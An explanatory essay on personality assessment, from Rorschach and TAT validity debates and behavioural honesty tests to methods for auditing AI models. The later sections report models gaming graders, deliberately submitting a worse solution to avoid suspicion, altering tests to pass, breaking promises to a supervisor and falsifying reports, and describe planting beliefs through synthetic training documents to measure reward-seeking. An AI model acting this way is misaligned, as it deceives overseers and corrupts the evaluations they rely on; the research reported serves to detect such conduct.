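Freud used "projection" to mean a defence in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits to others. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) found little laboratory evidence for this defence. But most projective tests need only the weaker and fairly uncontroversial assumption that people's needs, traits and experiences influence how they interpret something ambiguous. For instance, a hungry person might be quicker to see a sandwich in an inkblot.

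The projective hypothesis is that a tester can learn about a person from what they see in an ambiguous picture. This is difficult because someone who sees a sandwich in an inkblot may be hungry or work in a café, or the blot may just look like a sandwich. Supporters argue that people can't easily tell which answer would make them look good, and that their answers may reveal conflicts or wishes they don't know they have.

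### How a Rorschach session works

The Rorschach test consists of ten symmetrical inkblots, five in black and white and five with some colour. The tester hands over one card at a time and asks what it might be, then asks what made it look that way. This takes about 45 minutes, and scoring and interpreting the answers takes another hour and a half to two hours.

Testers can score the answers for more than 100 characteristics. Suppose someone says a whole blot is two bears dancing and the red patches are blood. The tester would record the location (the whole blot), the content (animals and blood) and the "determinants" (the features that prompted the answer, including movement and colour). The tester would also judge form quality, or how well the answer fits the shape of the blot.

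The tester then combines these codes into scores with psychological meanings. A high share of answers that fit the blot badly, coded as Distorted Form, supposedly indicates distorted perception of reality, and seeing an object and its reflection supposedly indicates narcissism. The tester decides whether a score is high by comparing it with norms, a record of how ordinary people score.

### From Rorschach to Exner

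The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published his inkblot test in 1921, and within about a decade it reached the United States, where several scoring systems competed. The most popular was by Bruno Klopfer, who refused to include norms. Samuel Beck and David Rapaport did include them, but from small and unrepresentative samples. By the 1950s and 1960s, critics were complaining that the test had no standard procedure, no adequate norms and little evidence of reliability or validity.

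John Exner seemed to have solved these problems in 1974 with his Comprehensive System, which had detailed rules for giving and scoring the test and extensive norms for adults and children. According to Viglione and Meyer, the system dominated teaching and practice in the 1980s and into the 1990s. In a 1995 survey, 82% of clinical psychologists said they used the Rorschach at least occasionally, and a 1992 estimate put the number of tests at six million a year. Exner was more interested in how people perceived the blots than in what they imagined there, and he did not regard the Rorschach mainly as a projective test.

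### Norms that made healthy people look disturbed

In 1999, Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian gave the Rorschach test to 123 adults who had never been in a psychiatric hospital and had not received psychological treatment in the past two years. About one in six scored in the pathological range on Exner's Schizophrenia Index, and 29% saw at least one reflection, which was supposed to be rare. The group's average for Distorted Form was .21, compared with .07 in the norms. A later study tested 100 children whose behaviour was healthier than average on a well-validated questionnaire for parents. The researchers wrote that, judged by the norms, the children's "distortion of reality and faulty reasoning approach psychosis".

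In 2001, Exner disclosed that his sample of 700 adults contained only 479 people, because he had accidentally counted 221 of them twice. Double counting alone is unlikely to have caused such large discrepancies. The norms for form quality also relied on scoring rules that Exner had since changed, which may explain some of the difference.

Defenders of the test offered other explanations, which *Roots of the Rorschach controversy* (Garb, Wood and colleagues, 2005) examines. Some suggested that Exner's sample was unusually healthy, but Exner told the critics that 15–20% of its members had sought professional help for problems such as grief or family difficulties. Others blamed the use of graduate students as testers in some studies, but Exner's own testers had included a professional musician and a retired tailor. Still others suggested that mental illness had become more common, but this would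 explain the largest discrepancies only if the average person had become as disturbed as the worst-scoring 4% of people a few decades earlier.

The most substantial reply came from the psychologist Gregory Meyer, who compared 69 scores from 2,125 people in nine countries with the norms. On average, these people looked only about 0.4 standard deviations more disturbed than Exner's sample. When the critics reanalysed the same data using 14 scores, the gap was about 0.8. Both figures can be right, because they average different sets of scores. The critics chose their 14 partly because those scores had differed so much from the norms in the 1999 study, which makes the average gap larger, but those scores also matter a lot when testers interpret results.

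*Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice* (Garb, Wood and colleagues, 2002) describes how such norms affected a psychologist in his sixties, called Dr. B. A licensing board had suspended his licence for a year after a period of depression and heavy drinking, and then had him tested. He looked largely normal on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire about symptoms and personality, but severely disturbed on the Rorschach, and the board did not return his licence. One of his Rorschach scores, a 4 on a measure of coping resources, was more than two standard deviations below Exner's average but close to the averages of 4.8 and 4.6 found in two studies of healthy older adults. The board returned his licence after one of the critics reviewed the testing.

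### Scorers, talkative people and failed predictions

Exner had reported that scorers agreed at .85 or better on every score. In a more rigorous study in 2000, two graduate students with at least three years' experience with the system independently scored the same 40 records. Their agreement was typically in the low .80s, and it fell below .85 on about half of the scores. On the Schizophrenia Index it was only .45 in one group and .56 in the other, so a patient's result on the index could depend a lot on who scored it. By comparison, scorers' agreement is at least .90 on every part of a standard adult intelligence test.

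The number of answers also matters. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something violent or morbid as someone who gives 14. Among psychiatric patients, the number of answers correlated between .25 and .60 with various signs of disturbance in Exner's system. In the 1960s, Wayne Holtzman removed this problem by developing a test with 45 inkblots and exactly one answer to each, but clinicians largely ignored it.

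Many of the scores also failed to predict what they were supposed to. Independent researchers usually found that Exner's Depression Index was unrelated to a diagnosis of depression. Other researchers had reported, from a single group of prisoners, that seeing reflections was a sign of psychopathy. In *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System*, Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2001) counted ten attempts to replicate this finding. The one that succeeded had 66 people, and the nine that failed had 631 in total.

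Lilienfeld and colleagues counted a Rorschach score as supported only if several sound studies by independent researchers consistently linked it to a particular symptom, behaviour or trait. Only a handful of scores met this standard, and most of those came from outside Exner's system. Even a supported score may not be worth the two or three hours it takes to obtain, because clinicians usually already have other information. In studies of clinicians' judgments, adding the Rorschach to that information almost never improved accuracy.

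### Why clinical experience did not expose the faults

Thousands of trained people used the test for decades and thought it worked. Garb and colleagues attribute this partly to two ideas Klopfer promoted. The first was that clinicians could validate the test themselves by interpreting a patient's answers without other information and then checking whether the interpretation fitted the case notes. This procedure has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same interpretation would have fitted a different patient just as well.

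Clinical judgment is also vulnerable to illusory correlation, the mistake of seeing a relation that isn't in the data. Studies by Chapman and Chapman in 1967 and 1969 showed that clinicians can become convinced that certain test answers go with certain traits when no such pattern exists. Suppose a psychologist expects depressed people to see damaged objects in the blots. Of 100 patients, 40 are depressed, and half of the depressed patients and half of the others see something damaged. The psychologist will meet 20 depressed patients who saw a torn leaf or a broken toy, and each will seem to confirm the theory. The 30 patients who saw such things without being depressed are easier to overlook, but counting them shows that the sign is equally common in both groups and so is useless for detecting depression.

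Clinicians also have little chance to notice that a test makes healthy people look ill, because they test few healthy people. A test that makes nearly everyone look disturbed will seem right about most patients.

Klopfer's second idea was that individual scores might mean little, but a skilled interpreter could combine them into an accurate picture of the person. This made negative studies of single scores easy to dismiss. In the 1950s, researchers tested the claim by asking Klopfer and other leading experts to use test results to pick out flight cadets with obvious personality disturbances, and the experts did no better than chance.

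Later defenders made the more modest claim that the Rorschach helps when clinicians combine it with other tests. In a 1985 study, psychologists and advanced graduate students tried to tell apart groups such as patients with schizophrenia and patients with bipolar disorder. They were right 58% of the time with the Rorschach, 76% with the MMPI and 74% with both. The two-point drop wasn't statistically significant, but adding the Rorschach didn't help much.

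### What the defenders got right

The Society for Personality Assessment, which grew out of an institute that Klopfer founded, answered the critics in 2005 with *The Status of the Rorschach in Clinical and Forensic Practice*. The paper relied largely on a meta-analysis led by Robert Rosenthal, a statistician who had not previously studied the Rorschach or the MMPI. The meta-analysis found an average validity of .29 for the Rorschach and .30 for the MMPI. The society concluded that the Rorschach was about as valid as other accepted personality tests and that its responsible use was justified. But it conceded that the Depression Index does not identify major depression, and it said that deciding from the Rorschach alone whether someone had been abused as a child was indefensible.

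The comparison with the MMPI is fair to the test as a whole, but it doesn't help a clinician interpret a particular score. An average of .29 could come from a few good scores and many useless ones. Joni Mihura and colleagues therefore examined the 65 main scores of Exner's system separately in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013). The average correlation was .27 with external criteria such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, and .08 with self-reports and similar measures. About 30 scores had good or excellent support, 10 had modest support, 13 had little or none, and 12 had not been tested in any relevant studies.

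The critics accepted this review as accurate and unbiased and withdrew their call for a moratorium on using the test in practice. They still suspected that unpublished negative results would weaken the evidence for four of the scores, and added dissertations to test this. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues disputed how the critics had done this in their reply, *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*. *Introduction to R-PAS* (Mihura and Meyer, 2018) describes a newer scoring system designed to replace Exner's and deal with the main criticisms.

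The low correlation with self-report is what we would expect if the Rorschach picks up things that people don't report, but it can't show whether the test works if defenders count both agreement and disagreement as support. Wood and colleagues point out that Meyer and other researchers originally predicted that many scores would agree with self-reports, and that defenders changed their view only after repeated studies found no agreement. The .27 correlation with external criteria is better evidence because it could have come out at zero.

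Both sides accept the scores for disordered thinking, which rely on incoherent or illogical remarks and on answers that don't fit the blot. They also accept a scale of dependency on others and one that predicts how well patients respond to treatment. Disordered thinking is the clearest success, perhaps because someone who talks incoherently about an inkblot is showing the symptom itself. A psychiatrist would notice the same kind of speech in an interview. The tester doesn't have to assume that bears or reflections have a hidden meaning, so this use of the test barely depends on the projective hypothesis.

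### Telling stories about pictures

The Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced in 1935, uses pictures of ambiguous situations, such as a woman gripping the shoulders of a man who seems to be pulling away. The person being tested makes up a story about what led to the scene, what is happening, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. The full set has 31 cards, one of them blank, but most testers use five to twelve, and they don't all choose the same ones. In a survey of nearly 100 psychologists working in juvenile and family courts, only 3% used any standard scoring system. The rest presumably relied on their own judgment.

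This makes it easy to explain away a wrong result. The tester can count violent stories from an aggressive person as a success for the test. If a gentle person tells violent stories, the tester can say that the person is suppressing their aggression or only fantasises about being aggressive.

David McClelland and his colleagues used pictures more rigorously. They chose pictures likely to prompt stories about achievement and wrote explicit rules for coding the stories. They argued that the stories reveal implicit motives, which are needs people aren't aware of, while questionnaires reveal self-attributed motives, which are needs people believe they have. A man might tell many stories about inventors and athletes yet describe himself as easy-going. In McClelland's theory, both results could be correct. Implicit motives should predict what people do over the long term without outside direction,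 such as how far they get in a career, and self-attributed motives should predict how they respond to structured tasks.

The theory implies that the two measures should hardly correlate, and they hardly do. In 1992, Spangler averaged 36 correlations between picture-based and questionnaire measures of the need for achievement and got .09, close to the .13 that Köllner and Schultheiss later found for motives in general. But a poor test would produce a low correlation too. Scores on the picture test correlate only about .30 with scores from a retest several weeks later. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80, even a perfect relation between the two motives would produce a correlation of only about .49, and correcting the .09 for this gives about .18. Unreliability therefore can't fully explain the low correlation, though the picture test may also partly measure something other than motives.

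Winter and Stewart suggested that retest correlations are low because people think they should invent new stories the second time. When they told students to write stories as similar as possible to their first ones, the retest correlation for the need for power was .61, compared with .27 for students told to write different ones. A later study found the reverse, with correlations of .38 for students told to write similar stories and .52 for those told to write different ones. The correlation was only .02 for students who received no instruction.

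The better test of McClelland's theory is whether the two measures predict different things. Spangler pooled 105 studies:

| Measure of need for achievement | Correlation with long-term outcomes such as income | Correlation with structured tasks such as school tests |
|---|---|---|
| Picture stories | .22 | .19 |
| Questionnaires | .13 | .15 |

The stories did slightly better at both, which is respectable for such an unreliable measure. But McClelland's theory implies that questionnaires should have done better in the right-hand column, and they didn't. Intelligence might explain part of the stories' advantage, since it correlates with both story scores and income, and few studies have controlled for it.

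### Inkblots for AI models

Two studies from 2026 gave projective tests to AI models that can interpret images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, worried that the standard questionnaires are in models' training data, which could let models pick the answers that look good. The classic projective tests may have the same problem. When the researchers showed Google's Gemini a TAT card, it named the test and the card number and listed common interpretations. (Its answer also mentioned GenPT, so it may have had access to information about the project, which makes this weaker evidence that the card was in its training data.) The researchers therefore used image generators to create new pictures and inkblots.

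In each session, a model playing an assigned character tells stories about eight pictures, describes ten inkblots and completes 20 sentences. A second model scores the answers and then, with different instructions, uses the scores to estimate the character's personality or risk of depression or suicide. The researchers tried three small models as the scorer and gave them all the same answers.

The truth, for this purpose, was the label attached to the character. The researchers used 15 anime characters with personality ratings from an online database, and 15 profiles of simulated counselling clients with known levels of depression and suicide risk. The comparison was with standard questionnaires that the model answered in character:

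| Task | Questionnaire | GenPT scored by Qwen3 | GenPT scored by Phi-4-mini | GenPT scored by Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five levels correct | 37% | 33% | 24% | 29% |
| Letters wrong in four-letter personality type | 0.73 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.67 |
| Depression level correct, out of 15 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Suicide risk level correct, out of 15 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The questionnaires did better on personality. Wang and colleagues think this is because the questionnaires' wording resembles the character descriptions. GenPT did better on depression, and on suicide risk with two of the three scorers. But these two tasks had only four levels to choose from, so random guessing would get about four of the 15 right, and six or more right about 15% of the time. The questionnaires did no better than guessing on these tasks, and even GenPT's best results could easily be luck.

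The differences between the last three columns are a more serious problem. The answers were identical, so the differences can only come from the scoring. One scorer got the suicide risk right for six characters and another for one. Researchers found the same kind of disagreement with Exner's Schizophrenia Index when two people scored the same records.

Wang and colleagues see GenPT's main advantage as its resistance to pressure to look good. They told the model either that it was in a job interview and should show its best self, or that it was in a confidential counselling room and should answer honestly. Of the answers on the suicide questionnaire that changed, 71% became healthier under the first instruction and 88% under the second. GenPT's ratings showed no such consistent pattern, but random ratings wouldn't either. Its ratings of depression and suicide risk agreed with its own earlier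 ratings no better than chance, and often worse.

Several of the inkblot codes depend on whether an answer fits the blot and whether people commonly give it. Nobody has recorded what people usually see in these new blots, and the scoring model receives only the written answers, so it has to judge how well "a moth" fits a blot without having the image. Other codes link colour to emotional control and shading to distress, but the reviews that Lilienfeld and colleagues cite found no well-demonstrated relation between colour and emotional control or between shading and anxiety.

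Even a reliable version of GenPT would show only that one model can identify a role that another is playing. An auditor wants to find a motive that nobody has described to the model, and success with assigned characters is weak evidence that the method could find one.

### Aggression in the stories of 15 models

*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without assigning them a character. Each model saw seven of the original TAT cards and wrote 63 stories. Four models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight aspects of how people understand themselves and others. In an earlier check on 90 stories that trained people had scored, the four models' ratings correlated between .60 and .68 with the human averages.

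The models did best on understanding why people act as they do and on portraying complex characters. Their lowest averages, between 4.92 and 5.54, were for self-esteem, moral commitment and handling aggression. A low score for aggression means that the stories deal with aggression less maturely, not that the model is peaceful, and a high score requires a story to acknowledge hostile feelings. Dzega and colleagues conclude that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression", but this seems too strong when the averages are well above the middle of the scale.

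Dzega and colleagues suggest that the low scores may arise because training leads models to avoid hostile material, or because models guess they are being assessed and try to look good. Earlier research had found that models describe themselves more favorably on personality questionnaires when they can infer that they are being tested. Dzega and colleagues did not test whether their models had guessed, though the use of famous cards makes this more likely. They acknowledge that the low scores could instead reflect a genuine limitation.

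This study avoided some of the faults of the human tests. Every model saw the same cards, the scoring followed explicit rules, and each model's average was stable over repeated stories. But the study had no norms to show what a score of 5 means for a model, and it did not compare the scores with the models' behavior elsewhere. The four raters were also among the 15 models tested, so they rated their own stories, whereas Contreras did not let models judge replies from their own developer's models.

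Ability is probably the biggest confounder. In people, two of the eight ratings correlate with intelligence. Among the models, GPT-5 had the highest overall average (6.7) and an older Llama model the lowest (5.1), and larger and newer models generally scored higher. We would see the same pattern if the ratings measured how well a model writes fiction.

An auditor could test some of these explanations. If a model's aggression score rises when the auditor asks it for a crime novel instead of a story about a picture, the model can portray anger well enough and was probably avoiding it before. If the score rises when new pictures replace the famous cards, the model may have been responding to the test. If the score stays low in both cases while the model writes skilfully about other emotions, a limitation specific to aggression becomes more plausible, though the auditor would still need to find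 out whether that limitation affects anything besides fiction.

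## Observing conduct when the subject does not know what is being tested

Someone who writes a thoughtful story about anger may still shout at waiters. To find out who shouts, a tester can put people in a situation where they might, and record what they do. People who don't know what the tester is looking for have little reason to adjust their conduct.

The main drawback is that a staged situation often yields only one observation per person, while a questionnaire can cover fifty topics in ten minutes. Staging may also require deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Conduct also needs interpreting, since a man who returns a lost wallet may be honest or may have noticed a camera.

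### Letters and visits

In LaPiere's study of hotels and restaurants, proprietors sounded far more hostile on paper than in person. According to the lecture notes *Attitudes and Behaviour*, he travelled with a young Chinese couple between 1930 and 1932 and visited 251 establishments, only one of which turned them away. Six months after each visit he wrote to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 replies, 118 were refusals and one was a yes. Another 128 places that the group hadn't visited gave much the same answers, so the visits probably hadn't influenced the replies.

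LaPiere asked in his letters and watched on his visits, but the two also differed in who responded and what they knew about the guests. A waiter or desk clerk dealt with the couple, while an owner or manager probably answered the letter. The couple were charming and well dressed, spoke unaccented English and usually had an educated white American with them (though staff also served them 31 times in his absence). The letter mentioned none of this, so a proprietor who honestly answered no, picturing different guests, could still have welcomed this couple.

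A more specific question might have predicted the visits better. The same notes describe a later study of married women, in which attitudes towards birth control correlated only .08 with use of the contraceptive pill over the next two years, while attitudes towards using the pill during those two years correlated .57 with use.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere never meant to show a gap between attitudes and behaviour. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he blamed questionnaires for failing to measure it. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, likewise holds that we can infer attitudes only from behaviour.

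Even so, the visits were a poor measure of prejudice. A prejudiced clerk may have served the couple for the money or to avoid a scene. Because all but one of the establishments served them, the visits can't show which proprietors were more prejudiced.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the letters and visits need not conflict, because refusing by letter is easy and turning away a polite guest at the desk is hard. A mildly prejudiced proprietor might refuse only by letter, while a strongly prejudiced one might also refuse in person. The puzzling case would be a proprietor who wrote a welcoming letter and then turned the couple away at the desk.

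### Tempting children to cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May avoided some of these problems by testing the same people repeatedly. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal at school, at home and at parties.

In one test, children answered questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, then returned the papers with a key and asked the children to mark their own work, so they could see any altered answers. In another, children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very high score meant that a child had peeped. To test stealing, the researchers handed out puzzle boxes that each contained a coin and checked which boxes came back without it. To test lying, they later asked the children whether they had cheated.

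Opportunity affected cheating but didn't fully explain it. Time magazine reported on May's tests of 245 children at a Manhattan school, where 3% cheated even when teachers watched so closely that copying was nearly impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheats passed notes.

Hartshorne and May studied whether children who cheated in one situation also cheated in others. On average, two different tests of deceit correlated at only about .23, while two chances to copy from an answer key correlated at close to .70. They concluded that honesty is not a general trait and that children have separate habits for particular situations, so a boy who copies spelling answers may never steal a coin.

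### Averaging over many occasions

Mischel, the psychologist whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* made such low correlations famous, drew a similar lesson. He wrote that researchers since Hartshorne and May had assumed that if personality were stable, people would rank in the same order in every situation, and that this assumption had misdirected their search for consistency. A person's conduct may instead vary from one situation to another in a stable pattern. For example, a girl might reliably cheat on tests she fears failing and play fair at games.

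Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers were expecting too much from single acts. One act is like one exam question, and nobody would rank students on one question. He showed that measures of several kinds of behaviour and feeling become more reliable when researchers average them over more occasions.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected rise. If any two tests correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* tests should correlate with the average of *k* other tests at:

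*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = .23 and ten tests, this is 2.3 ÷ 3.07, or about .75. A similar calculation gives the correlation between the average and one new test:

| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 4 | .54 | .35 |
| 10 | .75 | .42 |
| 30 | .90 | .45 |

The middle column supports Epstein, since ten tests rank children fairly consistently. The right-hand column shows why Mischel's objection still matters. However many tests researchers average, the correlation with the next single test can't exceed about .48, the square root of .23. Of 100 children who were more honest than average over ten tests, about 64 would be more honest than average on an eleventh.

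So the low correlations don't refute a trait of honesty, but they limit what it can predict. An average over many tests is useful to someone choosing a treasurer for the next twenty years, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular child will take a particular coin.

The formula also assumes that all the tests correlate equally. Ten tests of copying from an answer key would produce a very steady average, but it would measure only copying. To measure honesty in general, the tester needs tests that involve different kinds of temptation.

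### Matched job applications

An audit study applies the same approach to organisations. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign the names at random, so that applicants with typically Black and typically white names have the same qualifications on average. The employers think they are dealing with ordinary applicants.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants. Having a typically Black name lowered an applicant's chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. If we treat the applications as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 0.3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

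A single company is harder to judge. With 1,000 applications and a contact rate of 25%, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the average gap, so chance could easily make a fair company appear to discriminate or hide discrimination that exists. The study did somewhat better than this because it sent several applications to each vacancy and could compare them.

Kline and colleagues still found evidence about individual companies, because the gaps varied a lot between companies and persisted over time. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule that should limit false accusations to about 5% of the companies named, or roughly one.

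A single rejection is almost no evidence of discrimination, because about three-quarters of the applicants with white names heard nothing either. Even a company's full record doesn't reveal a motive, because the gap in replies could be the same whether its recruiters dislike Black applicants or expect customers to.

### Strong effects and weak rankings

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2018) found that tasks with large and dependable average effects are often not good at telling people apart. The researchers gave people seven classic laboratory tasks twice. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. These tasks are popular because they produce an effect in nearly everyone, but their retest reliability ranged from 0 to .82 and was surprisingly low for most of them.

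A ranking depends on differences between people. Reliability is the variance of people's true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose a task slows people down by 80 milliseconds on average, and the standard deviation is 20 milliseconds for their true scores and 30 for the errors. Its reliability is 400 ÷ (400 + 900), or about .31.

Now suppose a second task has the same average effect and the same measurement error, but the standard deviation of people's true scores is 60. Its reliability is .80. The first task still has the larger average effect when measured in standard deviations, about 2.2 against 1.2, because people respond to it more similarly. Researchers who choose tasks for their dependable effects therefore tend to choose tasks that rank people unreliably.

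LaPiere's visits are an extreme case, because nearly everyone behaved the same way. An auditor of AI models can make the same mistake by choosing a scene in which almost every model cheats. Such a scene makes a striking demonstration, but one in which some models cheat much more often than others is more useful for comparing them.

### Models that recognise the scene

Running one scene thousands of times removes most of the random error from a model's results, but it only shows how the model behaves in that scene, just as ten tests of copying only measure copying.

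A more serious problem is that the model may realise the scene is staged. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about testing while it works.

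There is now evidence that some models reason about how they will be graded and act accordingly. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and high-scoring conduct becomes more likely. A model can therefore benefit from working out what the grader checks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On tests designed to bring out this kind of thinking, the models reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

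A model may also think about its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

Awareness of being evaluated can change what a model does. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence that such awareness affects behaviour than anything a model writes about its reasons.

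It is hard to predict whether a model that suspects a test will behave better or worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. Another model thought a grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. A model that thinks the testers want to see cunning might misbehave to please them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in private than it did in the test.

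### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would look like a test, so they put it into the model's training. ("Belief" here means information that a model acts on.)

Their method works as follows:

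1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code while users prefer another. For example, the grader may reward "list comprehensions", which build a list in one line of Python, while users prefer ordinary loops that do the same job.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
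3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of the documents.
4. The researchers calculate how often each copy uses comprehensions and subtract the second rate from the first.

If a model uses comprehensions 80% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. A model that simply liked comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies and have a gap of zero.

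Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, where rates have little room to move. The researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the odds when averaging over tasks. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

The researchers made sure the documents described only what the grader and the users prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model that had read about other models using comprehensions might just imitate them. They also used code styles that were equally correct, so a model had no independent reason to choose one.

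### Why the method needs two opposing preferences

The researchers first tried teaching a model one preference at a time. This didn't work because the results were ambiguous, as their shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains. A model that learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them may want to please the grader. But it may also infer that users like comprehensions, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind.

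The first of these alternatives happened in practice. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions, so it looked like a model that cared about European law. When the documents put the law and the leadership in conflict, the model cannot follow both.

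The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new training had moved it towards users, but not far enough. This is plausible, but it also means that the sign of a single gap doesn't reliably show whom a model serves.

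The researchers also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in one of the trained models. It rose from 2 to 15 in the other, which Redwood had independently judged to have learned to cheat less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to alter tests.

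### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in the same training run. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law against one another in all six pairs. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three code styles and two directions for each pair.

Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, while the gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less. This helps to rule out the possibility that later versions just absorb documents better, which should have affected all the gaps. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some of the longer ones.

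Code style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
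|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also had the larger gap in a second scene, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

### Why one scene says less than a changed belief

The late version of o3 broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning from them that the grader rewarded finishing the job. An auditor who had run only that one scenario would have seen a model that nearly always breaks its promises, and could have attributed this to indifference to promises, poor memory for them or a strong wish to help the user finish. None of these would easily explain why the rate fell to 9% when the preferences in the documents were reversed.

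The same reasoning applies to good conduct. If the auditor had staged the scene only with the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty, that copy would have looked like a model that keeps its word 91% of the time. An honest model would behave the same way. The result matters for safety because the two should behave differently only when honesty conflicts with the grader's approval.

Psychologists can rarely test the same subject under opposite beliefs. Hartshorne and May could change the temptation, but they couldn't raise the same child twice with opposite beliefs about what teachers reward. The nearest equivalent is an audit study, which changes the name on an application and randomizes the rest. An audit study changes what the employer sees, while contrastive documents get closer to the motive by changing what the model believes about the people and systems it might be trying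 to please.

### What the gap leaves open

A large gap shows that the model's conduct depends on what it thinks the grader wants, but not why the model cares. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Telling these motives apart would require further experiments, such as ones using documents in which the grader's verdict no longer affects the model's training.

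The gap also shows only how the model treats the grader relative to a rival. Each pair of copies differs in two beliefs, one about the grader and one about its rival, so defying the leadership would produce the same result as obeying the grader. The code-style results make defiance an unlikely explanation, because the late version also favoured the grader over users and over European law. The honesty experiment used only the leadership as a rival, so it cannot rule out defiance on its own.

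The result also does not apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the tested versions had no safety training. They all came from one training run, and most of the tasks were short.

The documents may also change the model in unintended ways. Both sets made the early version of o3 break its promise far less often than before, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Comparing the two copies removes any effect that is equal in both, but the auditor is still drawing conclusions about the original from altered copies. The researchers found no clear sign that any copy doubted the documents, though a more capable model might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide its reaction.

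A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because a model can't act on a preference it doesn't recall. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned. In one transcript, a copy of o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. An auditor who finds no gap should check that both copies recall both preferences during the task.

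## Screening job applicants for integrity

A shop could test applicants' honesty by leaving money where they might take it, but a questionnaire is quicker and cheaper. However, applicants for a job at a till have an obvious reason to hide a history of stealing. Employers therefore want a test that dishonest applicants won't see through, or one that works even if they do.

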